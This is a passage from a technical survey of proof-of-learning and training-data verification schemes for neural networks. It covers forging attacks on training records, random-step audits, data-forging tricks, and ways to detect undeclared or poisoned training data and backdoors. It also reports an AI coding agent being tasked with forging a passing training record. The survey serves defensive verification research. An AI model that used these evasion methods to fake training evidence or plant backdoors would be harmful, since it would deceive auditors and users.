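The spoofs above all contain invented steps, so a verifier who replayed every step with an ideal tolerance would reject them. A more capable attacker would create a record in which every step is genuine and the last one produces the stolen weights, using less computation than honest training. The original scheme's security depends on the assumption that nobody can do this.

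Fang and colleagues tried several ways to forge a training record for a stolen model. Retraining alone doesn't reach the stolen weights, because independent runs end a full reference distance apart. For ResNet-20, that is more than the 55.5 units between the final weights and zero. The researchers then tried to steer training by choosing the order of the data. They took one step on each training example separately and measured whether it brought the forger's model closer to the stolen one. No example did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training on the stolen model's own answers. Since a batch update is the average of the updates from its examples, reordering the data seems unlikely to work. Fabricated data also failed, because reaching the stolen weights conflicted with training well. Finally, they let the forger use a doctored update rule that combined earlier steps to approach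 the stolen weights. The distance shrank steadily but remained well above zero after as much computation as honest training takes.

These failures support the assumption but don't prove it. For simple models whose error has a single lowest point, such as linear regression, every run that trains to completion ends at the same weights. Deep networks have many low points and many routes to each. A proof would have to show that knowing one of these points never reduces the computation needed to find a route to it, and learning theory had no such result. Fang and colleagues proved the weaker result that a forging method requiring little computation would have to keep producing records from a narrow set that honest training rarely produces. A verifier might in principle look for that pattern, but they leave open whether such a forging method exists.

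They conclude that nobody can currently prove the scheme secure. A proof would need a model of hardware noise, a representative subset, and an understanding of the routes by which training can reach known weights. They recommend relying more on cryptography, starting with stronger use of the commitments already in the scheme.

### Who trained first?

In an ownership dispute, both parties may hold the same weights and a record that passes. The verifier can then decide by the records' dates, so Fang and colleagues stress the timestamp that the original scheme requires. The timestamp defeats a thief even if the thief's spoof ends at the owner's exact weights and passes replay. This protection doesn't depend on the tolerance or the selection rule.

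Timestamping protects an owner only if they published a fingerprint of the training record before the theft. A thief who registers a spoof first would look like the owner. A thief can also train the stolen model a little further, so that its weights no longer match. Fang and colleagues leave aside spoofs for models that only behave like the original. Timestamps are of little use to a client who pays for training, because there is no rival claimant and the provider can be the first to submit a record without having done the work.

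The data hashes in the record also require a forger to prepare every batch in advance, not just those that the verifier replays. This adds significant work to attacks that alter images.

*PoLO* (2025) describes a scheme that ties ownership of a model to its training run. The scheme divides training into stretches and ends each one with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights. The key for each watermark comes from a hash of the previous weights, the trainer's identity and a secret number supplied by the verifier. A trainer can't choose a convenient key without knowing that number, and the watermarks form a chain because each key depends on the weights before it. The trainer has to register with the verifier before starting, so the scheme can't help the owner of a model that already exists.

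### Judging a record by the data it implies

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, consider ownership disputes in which the thief has the stolen model, the training data and every detail of the training method, including the random seed. Replay alone fails against such a thief. They also broke a scheme by Yunpeng Liu and colleagues (2023), which needs no training data and checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints. The forged record matched the honest one on five of them. The sixth, the largest jump between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in the honest record, but it was 0.021 there and 0.019 in the forgery.

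Chang and colleagues' own test measures how much the checkpoints reveal about real data. Honest training moves the weights in directions that depend on the examples, while a forger's method pulls them towards the stolen weights whatever the examples are. They prove that honest checkpoints share more mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another, with their data than checkpoints made by a manipulated training method do.

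Measuring mutual information directly is impractical with so many weights, so the verifier uses a substitute. The verifier never sees the training data. Instead, it uses the recorded checkpoints to construct a small set of synthetic images such that training on them closely retraces the record. It then trains three new networks on those images and measures their accuracy on a held-out test set. If several parties claim the model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record yields the highest accuracy.

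Chang and colleagues tested this on three image networks and two datasets against seven forged records, including one made with the tiny-learning-rate attack. With the largest synthetic sets, 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, the honest record scored higher than the forgeries in every case. The smallest ratio of honest to forged accuracy was 1.07 overall and 1.41 for the largest network on CIFAR-100. With 100 synthetic images on CIFAR-10, at least one forgery scored higher than the honest record for every network. A court would want to know in advance how large the synthetic set has to be, and no rule for that exists yet.

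In most of these tests, the hardest forgery to detect was training with an added penalty for distance from the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues had ruled this method out, but Chang and colleagues take it seriously because they assume that parties submit their training methods as executable programs, in which a verifier may not be able to find such a penalty.

The mathematical result assumes that no training method can reach the stolen weights with less computation unless it aims at them, and that finding data to produce a chosen update always takes more computation than the update itself. These assumptions are close to the claims that Fang and colleagues could not prove, so the newer scheme assumes that the third weakness is absent instead of removing it. The scheme also relies on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to catch dishonestly chosen starting weights, although the weights arranged by Zhang's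 team pass that test. It compares records and sets no passing score, so it gives little guidance when only one party presents a record, as in outsourced training. Chang and colleagues have not applied it to language models, for which the number of weights would be a serious obstacle.

### Different data, nearly the same update

A record can also be false in its list of data even when every checkpoint is genuine. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different batches can produce almost the same update, because each update uses only the average of the examples' gradients. If gradients were single numbers, two examples with gradients 1 and 5 would have the same effect as two with gradients 2 and 4. Thudi and colleagues call one dataset able to forge another if, for every step of a genuine record, it can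 supply a substitute batch $B'_t$ with

$d(U(W_t, B'_t), W_{t+1}) \le \varepsilon$

where $U$ is the training update and $\varepsilon$ the verifier's tolerance. The trainer keeps all the checkpoints and changes only the list of batches.

Thudi and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a company to remove their data from a model, as European privacy law may entitle them to. The company could retrain without the data, or it could swap the person's examples for others in the old record and present the result as proof of retraining. The company is in a much stronger position to cheat than a model thief, because it already has the genuine record. Thudi and colleagues say they are not attacking proof-of-learning as a defence against theft. They conclude that a sequence of checkpoints and batches cannot, by itself, prove that particular data were not used in training.

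Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the idea to counter membership inference, in which an outsider tests whether a given example was in the training set. They were able to produce a training record that left out the example in question for at least 98.8 percent of the training examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. The exceptions were outliers, because an unusual example has no close substitute.

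Whether a careful verifier would accept such records depends on how much error it tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the error from swapping data with the error from hardware noise on four small networks. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, replaying a single step on the same type of processor gave errors of at most about one millionth. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. With bfloat16, a two-byte number format common in modern training, the gap narrowed to about a hundredfold because the noise was larger.

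Replacing one example in a batch of 100 is much easier. In bfloat16, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the noise. The error was much larger early in training, when the model still does badly on the example and its gradient is large. Each example appears once in every epoch, so the forger needs a good substitute each time, including in the early epochs. A verifier who sets the tolerance close to the noise and replays an early step that includes the swap would probably catch it.

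Setting the tolerance that tightly is difficult without the trainer's hardware. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures noise of about $10^{-8}$ on one graphics processor and sets the limit there. An honest record from a different type of processor could differ by up to $10^{-6}$ and fail. They report that Baluta and colleagues favour a tolerance of zero and have proved that existing methods can't forge a batch exactly. A zero tolerance works if the verifier can repeat the arithmetic bit for bit. Suliman and colleagues also looked for exact substitutes in simple networks. They found that infinitely many may exist in theory, but that finding one made of valid images, with whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255, may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

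A dataset commitment also limits swapping. If the trainer publishes hashes of the batches during the run, the company in Thudi's example can't replace them years later when someone asks for deletion. But it could have prepared a false list from the start. Cryptographic proofs have the same weakness, because showing that a batch produces an update doesn't show that the trainer used that batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for verifying data removal with zero-knowledge proofs, therefore adds separate defences against the two known kinds of swap. A trainer can also deceive an auditor through its choice of training data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a model owner who knew some of the auditor's test data built a training set around it, and an inaccurate model then looked accurate to the auditor despite its cryptographic certificate.

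## How many training steps must a verifier replay?

The decoy attack works because Jia and colleagues have the verifier replay the largest updates, so a forger can predict which steps it will check. In a safer design, the trainer commits to the whole record before the verifier picks steps at random. The verifier may still miss every false step, but anyone can calculate the chance that it picks one. The number of steps it must replay depends mainly on how much of the record is false.

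### Seal the record, then draw the steps

*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) considers a client who rents training from a cloud provider and pays for the computing used. The provider might claim 10,000 steps and run only 1,000. A cryptographic proof of every step would take far too long, so the client asks for proofs of a few. The client chooses these steps after training, because a provider that knew them in advance could run them and skip the rest.

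In VeriML, the trainer instead records a fingerprint of the weights after every step and sends the client the complete list. The client picks steps at random only after receiving this list. For each one, the trainer must prove that the right batch turns weights matching the previous fingerprint into weights matching the next. Without the check on the starting weights, the trainer could respond to a check of step 10,000 with a correct computation on invented weights, such as all zeros, which make half the arithmetic trivial. The client also supplies a random seed that determines the order of the examples, so the trainer can't choose convenient batches.

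Suppose the verifier will check ten steps of a 200-step run and the trainer learns which ones before sealing the record. The trainer can compute those ten from any weights, make the neighbouring fingerprints match, and invent the other entries. This forgery takes 5 percent of the work and passes every time. If the trainer must seal the same record before the verifier chooses ten different steps at random, the forgery passes only if the verifier picks exactly the ten genuine steps, a chance of about one in 22 quadrillion.

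The random draw that picks which steps to replay should not depend on the sealed record alone. The trainer can freely choose parts of the record, such as the random strings mixed into the fingerprints, so a cheat could keep resealing it with new strings until the draw missed every false step. If the check catches a cheat 95 percent of the time, this would take about 20 attempts on average, and each attempt needs only some hashing.

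Xia and colleagues prevent this by combining the seal with a random number generated only after the verifier has acknowledged the seal. The number comes from drand, a public service whose operators jointly publish random numbers at regular intervals. The trainer can't predict it unless enough operators collude, but the protocol must also stop the trainer from submitting several seals and keeping the one with the most favorable draw. In a small demonstration, a trainer fabricated step 7 of a 20-step run. The drand number selected steps 6, 7 and 13, and the check of step 7 failed. In their larger tests, Xia and colleagues generated the random numbers on the verifier's machine, which gives outsiders no evidence that the draw was fair.

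Auditors can follow the same order when they check a finished model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a protocol in which the owner commits to the model before the auditor draws the test examples, then proves how the model performs on them.

### The chance of hitting a false step

Suppose a record has $N$ steps, of which $k$ are false, and the verifier draws $s$ different steps. The first draw misses with probability $(N-k)/N$. If it does, $N-1$ steps remain and $k$ of them are still false, so the second draw misses with probability $(N-k-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The chance of hitting at least one false step is

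$P = 1 - \frac{N-k}{N} \cdot \frac{N-k-1}{N-1} \cdots \frac{N-k-s+1}{N-s+1} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$

A verifier that replays ten steps drawn at random from 200 has a 5 percent chance of catching a false step if the run contains one, 23 percent if it contains five and 41 percent if it contains ten. Xia and colleagues simulated 500 audits for each of several cases and got rates within about two percentage points of these.

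The formula is simpler if the verifier decides about each step separately and checks it with probability $p$. Each false step then escapes with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ escape with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$

If the verifier checks 1 percent of the steps, as Liu and Sharma do in their experiments, it has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false step when there are 300, and a 1 percent chance when there is only one. These probabilities don't depend on the length of the run.

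Xia and colleagues also calculated how many draws a verifier needs in a 200-step run:

| False steps | Draws for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 190 | 198 |
| 2 | 137 | 155 | 180 |
| 5 | 74 | 90 | 120 |
| 10 | 41 | 51 | 73 |
| 20 | 21 | 27 | 40 |

If a run has one false step and a verifier replays $s$ of its $N$ steps, chosen uniformly at random, the chance that the sample includes the false step is exactly $s/N$. A verifier who wants a 90 percent chance of finding it must therefore replay 90 percent of the steps, however long the run is.

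Sampling works much better when a fixed share of a long run is false. If that share is $f$, then $s$ draws all miss the false steps with probability of about $(1-f)^s$. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a provider claims 100,000 steps but runs only 70,000. Ten draws all miss the false steps about 3 percent of the time, and fourteen do so less than 1 percent of the time. These probabilities would be the same for a run of a million steps with the same share false. For a small digit-recognition network, proving one step took 12 to 17 seconds, while executing it in the same software took 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Fourteen proofs would therefore take three or four minutes, which is a large overhead for a short run but negligible for a long one.

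Zhao and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 checks because a provider has to fake a large part of the run to make a worthwhile profit. Catching smaller amounts of cheating takes more. For a 95 percent chance of catching a provider who fakes 5 percent of the steps, the client needs 59 random checks, and for 1 percent it needs 299. Even 299 checks cover less than half a percent of the 78,000 steps in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

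Random sampling therefore works well against a trainer who skips work, because skipping more steps saves more money but also creates more false steps to find. It is much weaker when the cheat needs only one false step. A thief's spliced record is false only at the join, and a provider could plant a backdoor with one tampered update, then train correctly from the altered weights. Checking 1 percent of the steps would miss that update 99 times in 100. Replaying the largest updates as well would expose a crude splice, but a malicious change can be small. A large enough fine may still deter a cheat who cares about money.

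The formulas also assume that replaying a false step always exposes it. But a verifier who allows a fixed tolerance can replay every step of the tiny-learning-rate spoof and accept them all. Xia and colleagues avoid this by requiring the replay to match the record bit for bit, which in their system requires the same type of accelerator and software as the trainer used.

### What it takes to replay one drawn step

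The trainer rarely saves the training state after every step, so the verifier usually has to start a little before the drawn step. Xia and colleagues save a checkpoint every five steps. To check step 38, the verifier loads the checkpoint from step 35 and replays steps 36, 37 and 38. The verifier replays three steps per draw on average, so ten draws from a 200-step run require about 30 replayed steps, or 28 if it doesn't repeat overlapping stretches. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the figures are 105 and 86. The researchers estimate that saving every step would add 4.8 percent to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights, and saving every fifth step would add about 1 percent.

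The extra replay also improves detection, since it exposes any false step along the way. For 200-step runs with five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten uniform draws would hit a skipped update directly 23 percent of the time but would include one in the replay 55 percent of the time. A careful cheat would therefore put a false step just before a checkpoint, because replays of later steps start from that checkpoint and usually don't include the false step.

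These checkpoints are small because the researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. One checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model takes about 61 megabytes. Training all the weights would make each checkpoint much larger.

A checkpoint also has to hold more than weights. Most language models are trained with AdamW or a similar optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients for every weight. With the usual settings, the average after step $t$ is

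$m_t = 0.9 \, m_{t-1} + 0.1 \, g_t$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient. AdamW divides this by the square root of a second running average, of squared gradients, to set the size of the change. Most of each update therefore comes from earlier steps. A verifier who loaded only the weights would have to start the averages from zero, would compute a different update, and would reject an honest trainer.

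A trainer who can make up the optimizer's running averages after learning which step the verifier drew could choose them so that a genuine gradient on a genuine batch moves the weights almost anywhere. The trainer must therefore commit to the averages along with the weights before the verifier draws a step.

A verifier needs the state of the random number generator because many training methods make random choices within each step. Dropout, for example, switches off a random part of the network, so a verifier with a different generator state would switch off different parts and get a different gradient. The positions in the data and in the learning-rate schedule matter for similar reasons. Xia and colleagues copied an honest record, altered the running averages in one copy and the data position in another, and resealed both. Both copies failed replay. When the researchers removed individual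 fingerprints from the record format, a trainer could swap the starting model, use undeclared batches, or forge the last checkpoint undetected.

Exact replay also lengthens training, because the trainer must use slower, repeatable operations throughout the run. For the 7-billion-weight model, the whole recording system added 13 percent to the training time on sequences of 512 tokens and 50 percent on sequences of 2,048. Hashing, sealing and saving checkpoints accounted for less than 1 percentage point of this. The added time is the same however few steps the verifier replays.

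Liu and Sharma make a similar complaint about an earlier scheme, which Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026) describe in *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning*. Liu and Sharma say the scheme's checkpointing and replay are burdensome for both trainer and verifier. Their own method replaces most of the checkpoint copying with short fingerprints of the weights.

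### Using the trainer's reports to choose steps

A verifier could reduce the number of draws by looking where cheating is more likely. Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, uses two numbers that training software already produces at each step: the loss and the size of the change in the weights. The trainer seals both with the record. The verifier then gives each step $i$ a score for how unusual its numbers are:

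$a_i = \frac{|d_i - \text{med}(d)|}{b_d} + \frac{|u_i - \text{med}(u)|}{b_u}$

Here $d_i$ is the change in loss since the previous step, $u_i$ is the size of the weight change, med is the median over all steps, and $b_d$ and $b_u$ measure the usual spread around each median. The 15 percent of steps with the highest scores form a high-anomaly group. The verifier draws about 80 percent of its sample from this group and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn. Honest training also produces odd steps, so only the replay determines whether a step passes.

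Suppose a verifier replays ten steps of a 200-step run that contains five false steps. It draws eight from a group of 30 high-anomaly steps and two uniformly from the whole run. If three of the false steps are in the group, the eight draws miss all three with probability 0.38, and the other two draws miss all five with probability 0.95. The verifier then picks at least one false step 64 percent of the time ($1 - 0.38 \times 0.95$), compared with 23 percent if all ten draws are uniform. If none of the false steps are in the group, the chance falls to 5 percent.

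The researchers tested the complete procedure on a 100-step fine-tuning run of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The steps drawn at random for checking included 35 and 51. The verifier passed seven steps and then rejected step 35, where the trainer had reported an update size of zero but the replay gave 0.085. It stopped there, having replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, including the time to load the model. The original training had taken 363 seconds. The verifier also rejected steps 19 and 51 when they were checked directly.

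The scores help more with some types of cheating than others. In three 200-step runs, the researchers secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, and the high-anomaly group contained three of the five each time. In three runs with five skipped updates, it contained none, one and none. Skipped updates, which leave the weights unchanged, were probably hard to detect because the learning rate in these runs declined gradually towards zero, so honest updates also became very small.

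To measure the effect on audit time, Xia and colleagues used a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights and a 100-step run. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many draws would give at least a 90 percent chance of picking a false step. They then timed audits with that many draws on the same honest run, so that no audit stopped early.

| Cheating used to set the number of draws | False steps in high-anomaly group | Uniform draws | Guided draws | Median time, uniform | Median time, guided | Change |
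|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 updates skipped | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

Some of these audits probably took longer than repeating the whole run. When the verifier checked all 100 steps separately, it replayed 395 steps, because many stretches overlapped, and took 766 seconds, or just under two seconds per step. At that rate, one pass through the 100 steps in order would take a little over three minutes and would expose every false step. The uniform audit with 37 draws took more than four minutes. Sampling saves the verifier time mainly on longer runs, where the same number of draws covers a smaller share of the steps.

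The savings in the table also depend on information that a real verifier lacks, because the researchers used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the number of draws. Suppose a verifier expected five steps with a raised learning rate and made 12 guided draws, but the trainer had skipped five updates instead. If none of the skipped updates fell in the high-anomaly group, the verifier would draw at least one of them only about 11 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for 12 uniform draws.

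A trainer can also produce this outcome deliberately, because the trainer writes the reports and sealing doesn't make them true. Xia and colleagues replaced the reports at the false steps with smooth, ordinary-looking values, and none of those steps remained in the high-anomaly group. The verifier then needed 92 guided draws for a 90 percent chance of drawing a false step, compared with 74 uniform draws. Replaying a false step would expose it whether or not its report was also false, so the trainer risks little by falsifying the report.

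The problem is worse with small budgets, because rounding gives every draw to the high-anomaly group when there are four or fewer. If a trainer cheats only on steps outside that group, the verifier can't draw any of those steps directly. It is safer to make enough uniform draws to reach the desired detection rate without the scores, and to add guided draws on top. This gives up most of the measured savings, but the detection rate no longer depends on what the trainer reports.

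## Can a verifier tell which data a model was trained on?

A verifier may want to know whether the trainer used an example it declared, or whether it used anything it did not declare. A client who pays for training on safety examples has the first question, and a regulator who suspects that a developer secretly trained on hacking manuals or pirated books has the second. The second is harder to answer because a verifier can test how well the model fits an example only if they have that example.

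Replaying random steps helps with both questions, because a step with a missing or extra example is a false step. But replaying a step takes as much computation as the original step, so the verifier can replay only a few. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need little enough computation to run on the whole record. They call the problem proof-of-training-data and set a stricter standard than proof-of-learning does. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to do less computation than honest training requires. A trainer with something to hide may be willing to do more, so the stricter standard covers every forger whose computation is feasible. In their protocol, the verifier sees the data, the code and the checkpoints, and has to keep them secret.

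### An order fixed by the data

Before training, the trainer hashes every example in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, adds a number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

$s = H(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r)$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, $\|$ joins two strings, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that lets the trainer run the same data with several seeds. A public random number generator turns the seed $s$ into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the examples. The trainer holds out the last few examples in that order as a validation set. The verifier can recompute all of this from the hashes of the data.

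Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. A trainer who finishes a run on one dataset and then declares another must therefore declare an order that doesn't match the checkpoints. The seed also blocks two tricks from the earlier attacks. Forgers can't choose starting weights close to a stolen model, and they can't tailor a batch to the current weights, because they must fix all the data before those weights exist.

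The trainer must know the data in advance to compute the seed, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes. A trainer who receives data in large instalments can compute a new seed for each one. Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that a forger can't find a second dataset whose prescribed run ends at the same weights. A trainer can also follow the declared order but insert undeclared batches between the declared ones.

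### Models fit recent data best

To check the order, Choi and colleagues use an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. A model fits the examples it has just trained on better than it fits unseen ones, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure it by comparing the loss on an example $d$ with the average loss on the validation set $D_v$:

$M(d, W) = \text{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$

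A positive $M(d, W)$ means that the model with weights $W$ does better on $d$ than on unseen text. The useful quantity is the change in $M$ from one checkpoint to the next, $\Delta M = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$.

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, using each example at most once and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model fitted each of the 18 segments of data best at the checkpoint saved right after training on it. They found the same pattern in the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training it grew faint in the smallest model, probably because the learning rate had shrunk, but stayed visible in the largest.

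The test for a segment works like counting heads in coin tosses. The verifier draws $n$ examples from the data that the trainer declares for segment $i$ and counts how many have a jump above $z$, the median jump for the whole dataset:

$t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\Delta M(d_j, W_i) > z]$

If the segment has no special connection with the checkpoint, each example has a 50% chance of exceeding the median. The probability that 70 or more of 100 examples exceed it is then about 4 in 100,000. The comparison is fair because the seed assigned the examples to segments at random.

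A related test estimates an upper limit on how much of a segment the trainer skipped. By definition, 10 percent of the validation examples fall in the bottom tenth of the validation set's jumps. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so if the trainer skipped half of a segment, at least 5 percent of the segment should fall in that range. If only 4 percent does, the trainer skipped at most 40 percent. This assumes that the skipped examples are a random part of the segment.

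Both tests need only losses, which take about a third of the computation of a training step. Testing 1 percent of the data takes four loss measurements for each sampled example, so the total is about 1.3 percent of the training computation. The verifier can therefore test every segment, which also defeats the decoy attack, since the forger can't steer the verifier away from the invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues tried the tests on simulated cheating in GPT-2 runs:

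| What the trainer did | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joined two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint | A large jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints by blending two real ones | A smooth validation loss, but no peak for the declared data |
| Skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data | A higher estimate of the skipped share than for honest training |
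| Added 50 percent more web text to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights over that segment |
| Added 5 percent more data, made up of code from GitHub | The same |

The evidence on the second question, in the last two rows, is weaker. The loss tests did not detect the added data because the verifier had no copy of it. Only the size of the weight change revealed it, and a verifier needs to know what size to expect. If the trainer adds data to every segment, no segment stands out, so the verifier has to retrain a few at random. Each segment is about 5.6 percent of this run, and retraining one takes four times as much compute as all the loss tests combined.

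Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest addition of data to a few segments, small direct edits to the weights, and perhaps a learning rate secretly set lower than declared to shrink a suspicious change. They conclude that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. In both cases, a trainer has a strong reason to lie and needs little data to do it.

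Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, try to detect backdoors by replaying every training step as soon as the trainer finishes it. The auditor recomputes the update only for the last layers, which takes about a third as long as a full training step. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights on batches that contained poisoned examples. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, poisoning 10 percent of the batch made the model refuse 56 percent of harmless requests that contained a trigger, plus or minus 31 points. They report reliable detection at that level of poisoning.

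The auditor spends roughly 30 percent of the training computation, much more than sampling requires. The shortcut also appears to leave a gap, because the auditor never compares the earlier layers. A trainer who knows which layers the auditor checks could update those with the declared batch and the rest with the poisoned one. Checking more layers narrows the gap but takes more computation.

### A signed record of every step

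In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma require a declared batch for every change in the weights, instead of looking for traces of undeclared data in the finished checkpoints. If each step starts from the weights the previous step ended with, undeclared data can enter only through a falsely reported step. A verifier can expose such a step by replaying it, without knowing what the undeclared data was.

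A recording program runs beside the training code on the trainer's machine. It first records a hash of the starting weights, a hash of the compiled training function and a random number that it generates for this run only. It also limits the size of the training function, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the code. At each step the program then does the following:

1. It takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, and hashes the batch.
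2. After the update, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and averages.
3. It hashes the record so far, together with secret material, to get a random number that decides whether to check this step. The chance is 1 percent.
4. For a chosen step, it restores the earlier state and runs the recorded training function on the declared batch. It compares the resulting fingerprint, all the running averages and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
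5. It signs the entry together with a hash of the previous one, derives a new signing key and discards the old one.

The replay happens on the trainer's hardware during the run, and the verifier never trains anything. It checks the signatures, the random draws and the link to the finished model, and it checks that each step starts where the previous one ended. One processor core can do this while reading the record as a stream.

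The program takes the fingerprint at every step, and hashing billions of weights each time would be slow. It therefore first multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$, whose $l$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and hashes the much smaller product $\theta Q$. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to a row of weights that leaves this product the same must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in that row. This makes the random check of a single weight more likely to find a change that the fingerprint misses.

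That proof gives little protection against a small, carefully chosen edit. With 100 directions, a trainer could in principle hide a change to 101 weights in one row, and a weight picked at random from two billion would almost never be one of them. The case for the fingerprint therefore depends on experiments. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model so that it behaved differently on chosen text but kept the same fingerprint. The fingerprint detected every altered model they report. The closer an altered model's fingerprint came to the original, the less its behaviour on the chosen text could change without damage elsewhere.

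The program records a hash of each whole batch and a short hash of every overlapping window of a fixed number of tokens. Anyone with a passage can hash its windows and look for them in the record. If they are missing and the record is genuine, the trainer did not use that passage word for word. A lightly reworded copy would produce different hashes, so this check could miss reworded test data that leaked into training.

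Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and substituted text in training runs and compared their method with the 2023 one. With 1 percent of steps checked, their method almost always detected all three kinds of change at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The 2023 method rarely detected insertions, as its designers had expected. The new method's measured detection rates were close to the theoretical rates for random draws.

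These experiments spread the altered text evenly over the run, but a trainer would more likely concentrate it. Undeclared data packed into five steps would go undetected about 95 percent of the time.

For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two graphics processors, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In a short test on a smaller model, the training loss was identical with and without the recorder. Replaying the run on the same machine with the same compiled function avoids the disagreements between types of hardware that make a tolerance necessary.

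### Can the trainer tamper with the recorder?

All of this depends on the recording program, because the verifier repeats none of the computation. A trainer who extracts the program's signing secrets can sign a fake record that passes every check. The trainer also owns the machine, can read its memory, and can run the program any number of times.

Liu and Sharma protect the program with white-box cryptography, which scrambles code and is meant to keep the keys inside hidden even from someone who watches every instruction. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the record. They call this an engineering assumption, but past attacks on white-box cryptography give reason to doubt it. In a public contest in 2017, attackers broke all 94 programs that hid a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Some entries survived a second contest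 in 2019, but researchers later broke the three winners. The 2021 contest tested programs that hide a signing key, as Liu and Sharma's program must. Attackers broke all 97 entries, each within 35 hours.

The comparison is inexact because the contests gave attackers source code under strict limits on size and speed, whereas the recorder is a compiled program that changes its signing key at every step. Still, a trainer with a valuable model can spend months attacking the recorder, and the contest attackers needed hours.

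The program also sometimes has to call functions in the same Python session as the trainer's own code, where the trainer could replace those functions. Liu and Sharma add checks for such changes but describe them as a best effort. To test the software, they gave it to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and told it to produce a false record that would pass. It failed after eight hours. They say this was not a professional audit, and they don't claim the protection is complete. The agent's failure is weak evidence that a determined human team with better tools would also fail.

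A trainer who can abandon a run whenever the program draws a false step, and begin again, will also eventually get a clean record. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take 100 complete training runs, but the number depends on how many steps are false. If a run has 100 false steps, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is drawn, so a trainer would need fewer than three attempts on average. In Liu and Sharma's protocol, the verifier registers one attempt for each run's random number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. This works only if a trainer can't secretly start again with a new number.

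The scheme could drop the white-box assumption by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The security proofs allow for this version, but the overheads were measured only for the faster, obfuscated one. The obfuscated version seems adequate for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma have released, where few people would try hard to cheat, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between rival states.

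### Planting examples and testing for them

A customer who pays a company such as OpenAI to fine-tune a model gets no checkpoints and often no weights, and can only send prompts to the finished model. The obvious way to check whether the provider used the customer's data is a membership inference test, which looks for unusually low loss on the customer's examples. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this can't produce sound evidence, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without those examples. For instance, a model trained only on Wikipedia would still have lower loss on the Harry Potter books than on copies with the hero renamed, because so many Wikipedia pages discuss Harry Potter.

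Planting randomly chosen text in a document lets a verifier test whether a model was trained on it. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and the model later ranks that number among the $k$ most likely of all $N$ possible numbers. If the developer never trained on the article, the chance of such a ranking is at most $k/N$. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data, as long as the planted text is too meaningless to influence anything else on the web.

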